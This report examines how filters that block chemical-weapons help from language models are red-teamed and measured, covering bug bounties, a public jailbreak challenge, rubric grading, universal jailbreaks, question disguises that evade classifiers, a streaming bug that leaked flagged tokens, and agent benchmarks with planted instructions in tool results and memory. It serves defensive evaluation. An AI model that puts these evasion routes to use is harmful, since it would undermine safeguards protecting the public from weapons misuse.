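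Developers can largely ignore accuracy when deciding what to block. If a reply appears to offer practical help with a weapon, the filter can stop it whether or not the help would work, because legitimate users lose little when faulty weapon instructions are blocked. Uncertainty about accuracy matters more for correct details that look ordinary. A classifier built from a small model may lack the chemistry knowledge needed to identify such details as important, which is another argument for a more capable second stage.

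How complete an answer must be to be dangerous depends on the reader. An answer with a missing step may be useless to a novice but sufficient for an expert who already knows that step. Rubric grading needs a cut-off, such as half the score of an unprotected model's reply, but no fixed cut-off can mark the same level of danger for every reader.

A company can deal with these problems better if the system also has evidence from outside the text, such as a verified identity or the account's earlier prompts.

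### Models that people run themselves

A filter is separate software that an operator runs alongside a model, so it gives no protection when the operator switches it off, as Anthropic did for its contractors' conversations. People who download an open-weight model (one whose developer has published its parameters) and run it on their own computers can also leave out any filter that came with it.

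This affects how much a filter on a commercial service can achieve. Brown and colleagues (2025) define misuse uplift as the share of harmful tasks that an attacker completes with the help of a strong, guarded model, minus the share that a weaker model without safeguards would complete anyway:

uplift = r(attack on the strong model) − r(weak model)

If an attacker could complete 60% of a set of tasks with the guarded model and 20% with a model on a laptop, a perfect filter on the guarded model would reduce the share of tasks they could complete by 40 percentage points. If the laptop model improved to 50%, the same filter would reduce it by only 10 points, because the attacker would have a better alternative.

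The design of the researchers' benchmark shows how much depends on the choice of alternative. To exclude questions that weak models could answer, they kept only those that a small ensemble of open models usually got wrong. They accepted an answer as correct only if three stronger models agreed on it, and two of those, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3, also have public weights. Somebody with enough computing power to run either model could therefore get the accepted answer to every question without using a commercial service. The questions were multiple-choice and covered biology and cybersecurity, so they don't show that open models can guide anybody through a real chemical process.

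A filter on the most capable commercial models still matters where those models are better at the task, especially in long, difficult work where small errors accumulate. Companies that host open-weight models for customers can also run filters, and an open guard model makes that fairly cheap. People who run a model privately can avoid these filters, but they still need materials, equipment and practical skill, so controls on the sale of precursors protect against them as much as against anyone else.

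### Raising the cost of an attack

Developers still have good reason to use filters despite these limits. Glukhov and colleagues (2023) recommend treating harmful output as a computer security problem. Security engineers often manage risks they can't eliminate. They restrict access, monitor users and try to contain the damage from a failure. They aim to make an attack require more time, skill and risk of discovery than most attackers will accept.

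One drawback of disguising questions is that the answers get worse, as Cunningham and colleagues found when they gave Claude Opus 4 disguised GPQA Diamond questions. The model could reason through each problem before answering. Each question has four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. The last column shows the chance of ten correct answers in a row, assuming the answers are independent.

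| How the researchers asked | Correct answers | Ten correct in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Plainly | 74.2% | 5% |
| With one disguise | 49% | 0.08% |
| With the other disguise | 32.3% | 0.001% |

With the more damaging disguise, the model did only slightly better than guessing. With the other, it kept about half its advantage over guessing, but even that loss made ten correct answers more than 60 times less likely. A novice who can't tell right answers from wrong ones would have trouble using either disguise, but an expert might notice the mistakes and ask again.

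Cunningham and colleagues warn against relying on this effect because it differed greatly between the two disguises. The test also covered only one model and multiple-choice questions. Neither disguise used a code that makes sense only alongside the prompt, so the effect of such codes on the model's performance remains unmeasured. A more capable model may also cope better with distorted text, and this protection would then weaken with each new release. A developer should repeat the measurement for every new model, using chemistry questions and whichever disguises currently get past its filters.

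Researchers have also measured how long attacks take to find. In the red teaming of Anthropic's older pair of filters, people found four attacks that got the model to answer all the test questions in at least half the detail of an unprotected model, after an average of 27 hours' work by their own estimates. They found one such attack against the newer exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours. A single attack is too few to establish how much harder the newer filter was to defeat. The hours also cover only the first discovery, and anyone who is given a working attack can skip almost all of that work. How long an attack keeps working therefore matters as much as how long it took to find, and a company can stop it sooner by detecting it and retraining the classifiers quickly.

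## Testing the whole defence

A classifier can score well on a dataset and still fail in a product, because an attacker faces the guarded model, its filters and the surrounding software together. So developers also test the complete system. They write questions that match the threat, collect an unprotected model's answers, and build a grading method from those answers. They then run a fixed set of attacks and pay people to look for new ones.

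### Choosing the questions

The test questions should be ones that an attacker would need answered. Sharma and colleagues recommend this because difficulty varied so much in their first bug bounty, which paid outsiders for the weaknesses they found. More than 30 reports contained a half-detailed answer to the easiest of the ten questions, but only four contained one to the hardest. If all ten questions had been as difficult as the hardest, the same filter would have looked much stronger.

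A set of chemistry questions should cover every heading of the constitution, since a filter could be reliable on production and weak on evasion of export controls. But developers can't use the most dangerous questions they can think of, because hundreds of strangers will see them and some will get answers. Sharma and colleagues responsibly chose questions that were not themselves hazardous to share, so the bounty tested the filter only on substitutes for the most dangerous questions. A few vetted testers could repeat the exercise on sensitive questions and check whether the results agree.

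### The unprotected baseline

Next, the developers put each question to a helpful-only model to see how much dangerous knowledge there is to protect. If its answers are vague or wrong, an attacker may get nothing useful from the guarded model simply because that model does not know the chemistry, so the attacker's failure is not evidence that the filter works.

A baseline made from a helpful-only model's answers measures how closely a reply resembles those answers, not whether it is accurate. If the model keeps making the same mistake, a reply that repeats it gains credit and a reply that corrects it may lose some. A chemist should therefore check the baseline answers. Independent testers have a more basic problem, because they must either get a helpful-only version from the company or use a different model.

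### Grading by rubric

In rubric grading, one language model lists the key points of the unprotected answers. A second model grades an attacker's reply, giving it one point for each listed item the reply covers, and compares the total with the average for unprotected answers.

Suppose the question were how to bake sourdough bread, the rubric had twelve items, and an average unprotected answer covered eight. A reply would then need four points to reach half the unprotected score. A rambling reply that mentioned flour, water, salt and a hot oven would pass, though nobody could bake a loaf from it. A one-sentence explanation of why a particular baker's dough keeps collapsing might be all that baker needed, but it would get one point and fail.

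The rambling reply resembles what happened in the bounty, where most of the strongest reports exploited the grading more than they defeated the filters. They could do this because the rubric could reward length and did not reliably separate background knowledge from usable detail. Sharma and colleagues believe many of these replies were much less helpful than their scores implied.

Developers can make the grading stricter. In the later automated chemistry test, a model also had to confirm that each reply answered the original question. Cunningham and colleagues added a "strong pass" for replies with at least 75% of the detail an unprotected model gives, and paid extra for each one. A developer could go further by labelling each rubric item as background or usable detail and counting only the usable detail, so flour and water would earn no points. The one-sentence reply would still fail whatever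 items the rubric contained, so a human expert should also read a sample of low-scoring replies.

The grader can also malfunction. During a public challenge in 2025, Anthropic found that its automated grader had refused to grade about 1% of all submissions and 10% of submissions for one question. Rerunning the grader would have changed 0.26% of all results. Only a handful of people came close to winning, so even this small error rate could have affected the outcome, and the company regraded the submissions of two participants who had passed seven questions but not the eighth. A helpful-only grader that first converts disguised text into plain language should refuse less often.

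### Replaying known attacks

A fixed set of attacks takes little effort to run and tests every version of a defence in the same way. Sharma and colleagues used one to compare refusal training with filters, rerunning a random 10% of the prompts from their bounty. The last column shows how much each added part reduced the attacks' success rate.

| Version | Attack success rate | Reduction from the row above |
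|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | About 16% | |
| Model with refusal training | About 14% | 1.1 times |
| With an input classifier added | 2% | 7 times |
| With input and output classifiers | 0.5% | 4 times |

The last column depends on the order of the rows. The output classifier could only catch what the input classifier had missed, so the fourfold reduction does not show how well the output classifier would do alone. But that reduction is the relevant figure for a developer deciding whether to pay for both classifiers.

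A success rate of 0.5% is also a rate per prompt. If each prompt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, someone who sent 200 prompts would have about a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful reply. One harmful reply falls far short of a universal jailbreak, but a person with a script can send thousands of prompts.

Replaying attacks is most useful for checking updates. Sharma and colleagues recommend regression tests, which rerun old attacks on each new version, because a filter can improve overall while getting much worse against one kind of attack. These tests can't measure how well a filter works against attackers who adapt. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that developers who rely only on synthetic tests can fit their filter to a limited set of cases.

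### The first bug bounty

Sharma and colleagues tested the defence against people who could adapt by inviting 405 of about 800 applicants to attack it. They estimate that 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and were blocked at least three times. Participants received a description of the system's architecture and could earn up to $15,000 for a single strategy, depending on how many of the ten questions it answered. The questions covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so the result is not specific to chemistry.

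Over two months, participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). The researchers calibrated this estimate using participants' own accounts of their time, so it may be too high. Participants submitted 113 reports, none of which answered all ten questions in even half the detail of an unprotected model. Nine reports answered more than six questions at that level. At full detail, no report answered more than five, and the most successful participant answered six across all their reports.

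Participants had some advantages over real attackers. They learned which of their answers had passed, and for most of the programme they could revise a report once. But they got paid as soon as an answer reached half the unprotected score, so they had little reason to improve it further.

The bounty participants attacked a prototype filter that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which no company could sell. The bounty therefore showed that a very strict filter can withstand months of skilled attack, but not that a usable one can. Sharma and colleagues later built a version with far fewer refusals and replayed the bounty prompts against it, and fewer prompts succeeded. The researchers caution that nobody had designed those prompts to defeat the new version.

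Finding no universal jailbreak is also weaker evidence than it sounds. If 1.6% of people like these participants could find one, a group of 183 would include none of them about 5% of the time.

One report appeared to succeed at first. The investigation traced it to the deployment fault that let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had flagged a reply. That is about a fifth of an average reply in Anthropic's traffic, enough to contain a useful detail. Because the classifier had worked correctly, testing it alone would have missed the fault. Cunningham and colleagues also report finding infrastructure bugs that worked as jailbreaks, and they recommend testing from end to end in every environment where the system runs. Developers should repeat that test whenever they change the streaming software, even if the classifier stays the same.

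### A week open to the public

In February 2025, Anthropic let anybody attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by its classifiers. The challenge lasted a week and had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. It remains the largest published human test of a filter on chemistry alone.

Almost 14,000 people took part in Anthropic's jailbreaking challenge. The company's main figures cover the 339 who passed at least one level. They had more than 300,000 chats with the system over an estimated 3,700 hours. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks to be universal and another to be borderline, because it needed substantial changes for some questions and relied on the attacker supplying parts of an answer. The company paid the four winners a total of $55,000.

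This result is consistent with the earlier bounty's. If one skilled participant in 339 can find a universal jailbreak, a group of 183 has about a 58% chance of finding none. The comparison is rough because the questions differed and Anthropic counted participants differently in the two programmes.

Anthropic points out two ways the challenge was easier than a real attack. The automated grader told participants immediately whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, while in normal operation it could investigate accounts that kept triggering them and retrain the classifiers after a successful attack. But real attackers also have some advantages, since they can take longer than a week and don't have to tell the company what they have found.

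### Four filters and 21 findings

Cunningham and colleagues used similar bounties to compare four later systems. They counted a "high-risk vulnerability" whenever one attack got answers to at least six of eight questions, with half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. Some systems received far more attacks than others, so the main measure was the number of high-risk vulnerabilities found per thousand queries.

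The intervals in the table below are calculated from the published counts, assuming that findings follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for rare, independent events. A single finding is compatible with an expected number from 0.025 to 5.57, and dividing those limits by 198,000 queries gives the interval in the last row.

| System | Queries | High-risk findings | Findings per 1,000 queries | 95% interval |
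|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.010–0.032 |
| Single exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.001–0.032 |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.003–0.021 |
| Production system with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.0001–0.028 |

The production system's rate is less than a third of the rate for separate classifiers, but the intervals overlap widely. Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, so a direct test helps. If the two systems were equally robust, the 14 findings would still split at least this favourably for the production system about 15% of the time. At the same rate, the production system would have needed roughly 1.6 million queries, eight times as many as it received, for the two intervals to separate.

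The evidence is stronger for external classifiers that read the prompt and reply together, which all three newer systems use. Those systems had a combined eight findings in 993,000 queries. If they were no better than the older design, a result at least this good would occur about 4% of the time. Combining the systems after seeing the results makes this figure somewhat too favourable, but it supports the exchange classifier better than any single comparison in the table supports the probe.

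Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because queries from one person are not independent. The number of queries is also a poor measure of effort. The production system received about 198,000 attempts in an estimated 1,736 hours, or 114 an hour, which suggests that some participants used scripts. A participant who sends thousands of nearly identical prompts lowers the measured rate without making the filter any stronger.

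The systems also guarded different Claude models, and the researchers replaced four of the eight questions before testing the cascade. They gave participants the old questions with their rubrics, which should have made attacks easier to develop. They also raised the maximum reward to $35,000 and paid less for attacks that answered fewer questions, which may have discouraged people from reporting partial successes. The net effect of these changes on the later counts is unknown.

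### The universal jailbreaks that people found

The bounties on the first two systems produced five attacks that answered all eight questions at half detail, four of them against the separate classifiers. The bounty on the production system produced no such attacks. For the cascade, Cunningham and colleagues report only that no single attack answered every question in about as much detail as an unprotected model would, which is a harder test for an attacker to pass.

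The researchers disclose in a footnote that expert red teamers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. The cascade's bounty had missed these jailbreaks, even though it involved nearly three times as many queries as the production system's bounty. The lack of universal jailbreaks found in the production system is therefore good evidence that they are hard to find, but weak evidence that none exist.

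Requiring an attack to work on all eight questions also excludes some dangerous strategies. Suppose a jailbreak works on 80% of the questions in a domain, which would make it universal by FAR.AI's definition. It would work on all of eight randomly chosen questions only about 17% of the time (0.8⁸), so it would usually not qualify as universal under the bounty's rules. It would work on at least six about 80% of the time. Buyers should therefore pay more attention to the number of high-risk findings than to whether any attack worked on all eight questions.

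Discovery times are also a useful measure, but they are very uncertain because there were so few findings. Participants took an average of 33 hours to find a high-risk vulnerability in the cascade. The only finding against the production system took 30 hours, the longest time to a first finding for any system.

### From partial answers to a finished process

A bounty measures answers to questions, but the danger lies in somebody completing a whole process. Sharma and colleagues connect the two with their illustrative model of a process with many steps. The attacker's 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step comes from their best red teamer, and otherwise the attacker gets half the detail. They assume that a person completes a step 95% of the time with full detail and 50% of the time with half:

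success per step = (0.6 × 0.95) + (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.77

An unprotected model always gives full detail, so its figure is 0.95. Raising each figure to the power of the number of steps gives the chance of completing the process.

| Steps | Unprotected model | Guarded model | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 27% | 2.9 times |
| 20 | 36% | 0.54% | 67 times |
| 50 | 7.7% | 0.0002% | About 36,000 times |

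The researchers report a median reduction of about 100,000 times for 50 steps, based on random sampling from the model. The direct calculation gives a smaller but similar figure. For a short process, the attacker still has a better than one-in-four chance against the guarded model.

The large reductions depend on steps succeeding or failing independently. The next table changes that assumption for a 50-step process. In the second row, an attacker who gets a partial answer can ask once more, with the same chance of getting full detail.

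| Assumption | Chance with the guarded model | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Every step is independent | 0.0002% | About 36,000 times |
| The attacker can retry each partial answer once | 0.15% | 51 times |
| The attacker has a 1% chance of holding a universal jailbreak | 0.077% | 100 times |
| Answers have full detail at every step or at none | 4.6% | 1.7 times |

In the third row, there is a 1% chance that the attacker has a jailbreak that gives full detail at every step. Otherwise, the original model applies. That 1% chance accounts for almost all of the remaining risk. Under this assumption, the filter can't reduce the risk by more than a factor of 100, however well it blocks other attacks. Finding and closing universal jailbreaks therefore matters much more than lowering the success rate on individual questions.

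The retry calculation probably understates the filter's protection, because a novice may not realise that an answer is incomplete. Sharma and colleagues also consider their 60% figure too high, since it comes from their best participant and an imperfect rubric. But they acknowledge that real attackers could recover from some errors by asking further questions. The model is more useful for showing which assumptions matter than for estimating the risk.

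It also leaves out what people could do without any AI. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticises red teaming in general for this, because exercises usually stop when harmful text appears and rarely measure what a motivated person could achieve with ordinary tools such as web search. Suppose somebody with a search engine completed each step 70% of the time. Their chance of finishing five steps would be 17%, compared with 27% using the guarded model and 77% using the unprotected one. The filter would have cut the model's contribution from about 61 percentage points to 10. If they could complete each step 77% of the time with the search engine alone, the guarded model would add nothing.

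Measuring that baseline properly would require a controlled study with human participants. For chemical weapons, researchers would have to use harmless processes of similar difficulty, which would leave some doubt about how well the results applied to real weapons.

### What the chemistry benchmarks test

Published chemistry benchmarks cost much less than a bounty, but most of them test models without the filters a product would include.

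| Benchmark | Material | What it tests | Defences compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChemSafetyBench (2024) | More than 30,000 prompts | Chat models | None |
| SoSBench (2025) | 3,000 prompts in six sciences | Chat models | None |
| ChemMat-AgentSafetyBench (2026) | 432 cases | Models using scientific tools | Six simple defences |

*ChemSafetyBench* (Han, Tang and colleagues, 2024) tested ten models on questions about the properties, lawful use and synthesis of some 1,700 substances. The models did little better than guessing on properties and lawful use. To grade the synthesis answers for safety, GPT-4o extracted the chemical names, a separate tool looked up their official hazard classes, and GPT-4o used those classes to score the answers. Rewording the requests increased the share of unsafe answers but tended to make the chemistry worse. All ten models are now old, so the scores are mainly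 of historical interest.

A company could run these prompts through its own filter, but a low blocking rate would not necessarily mean the filter was faulty. Many of the substances are controlled drugs, industrial chemicals or goods that are dangerous to transport, which a chemical-weapons filter should ignore. Some of the questions are about health hazards, and blocking a correct answer could put somebody at risk.

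*SoSBench* (2025) takes its prompts from regulations in chemistry, biology, medicine, pharmacology, physics and psychology. It replaces regulated terms with specialist synonyms, so a model needs scientific knowledge to recognise the hazard. The chemistry prompts are therefore a good source of test prompts for a filter built from a small model, which may lack that knowledge. The filter's developer would first have to remove prompts outside its scope and add harmless ones in equally technical language.

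The most recent of the three comes closest to testing a defence. For *ChemMat-AgentSafetyBench*, Yao, Gao and colleagues (2026) built a simulated research assistant that searches literature, proposes structures, predicts properties and assesses syntheses. Each case steers it towards a known hazard through the user's messages, the tools' results or its stored memory. A separate model grades the final output on four levels, from a refusal or irrelevant reply (L0) to a complete procedure (L3), and only L3 counts as a successful attack. This standard is stricter than half a rubric score, though nobody checked whether the procedures would work.

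Without defences, four models produced complete procedures in 442 of 1,728 runs (25.6%), with rates for individual models ranging from 8.6% to 36.8%. General defences that warned the model about untrusted text, detected planted instructions or filtered tool results left success rates between 15.0% and 22.5% on the attacks they could observe. A registry of known hazards reduced the overall rate from 25.6% to 9.2%, and a check on proposed chemicals and final outputs reduced it to 11.0%.

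The registry had an advantage because every case concerned an established hazard. Yao and colleagues also did not report how often the six defences blocked legitimate work, so a defence that stopped almost everything could have ranked first. None of the six was a classifier trained on a chemistry constitution, so the comparison leaves open how one would perform in this setting.

A separate experiment tested existing chemistry agents on harmful tasks and matched harmless ones. SKY completed 45.4% of the harmful tasks and 71.2% of the harmless ones. CACTUS completed none of the harmful tasks but only 4.2% of the harmless ones, so its apparent safety mostly reflects its limited ability. Filter tests also need both kinds of task. Developers should run each benchmark with the filter on and off, and attribute to the filter only the difference between the two runs.

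### Tests by governments and other outsiders

Companies designed, ran and reported all the bounties described here, so outside tests are an important check. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) red-teamed biological safeguards end to end with OpenAI and Anthropic and found dozens of vulnerabilities, including new routes to universal jailbreaks. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the government's summary of AISI's trends report, says that every system tested could still be bypassed in some way. It also says that safeguards are improving and that the institute's testers are taking longer to find universal jailbreaks.

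More recent findings also indicate that no defence is complete. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Filters that withstand manual attacks for weeks may fail sooner against such methods, so developers should include automated attacks in their own tests. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that AISI had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested. The institute said it had got AI systems to share instructions for making chemical and biological weapons.

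These accounts show that bypasses exist, but they are little help in comparing chemistry filters. They combine chemistry with other subjects, or omit how much effort an attack took and how often the filter blocked harmless users. No government institute appears to have published a 2026 test of chemistry safeguards alone. The AI Security Institute's September 2026 evaluation of GPT-6 Astra, for example, concerned unsanctioned cyberattacks in simulations. AISI, its US counterpart CAISI, and FAR.AI have all tested versions of Anthropic's classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues thank all three but do not report their results separately.

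Developers who want outsiders to trust a test can follow the conditions in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025). A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Under these conditions, red teamers must be more competent on average than individual novice attackers, have at least the same resources and information, and receive large payments for success. The safeguards under test must be no stronger than the deployed ones, apart from account bans. The developer may use the red team's queries to patch specific weaknesses but must not otherwise train on them, because the filter could then become good at stopping only that team.

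The safety case also covers what would happen if the safeguards suddenly stopped working. Its uplift model has to give an upper limit on the risk over at least the following month, so that the company knows how quickly it would have to respond. For a chemistry filter, the test therefore includes the time needed to detect a new jailbreak, retrain the classifier and deploy the update. A company can measure this time by having a red team use a working jailbreak without warning the staff who monitor the system.
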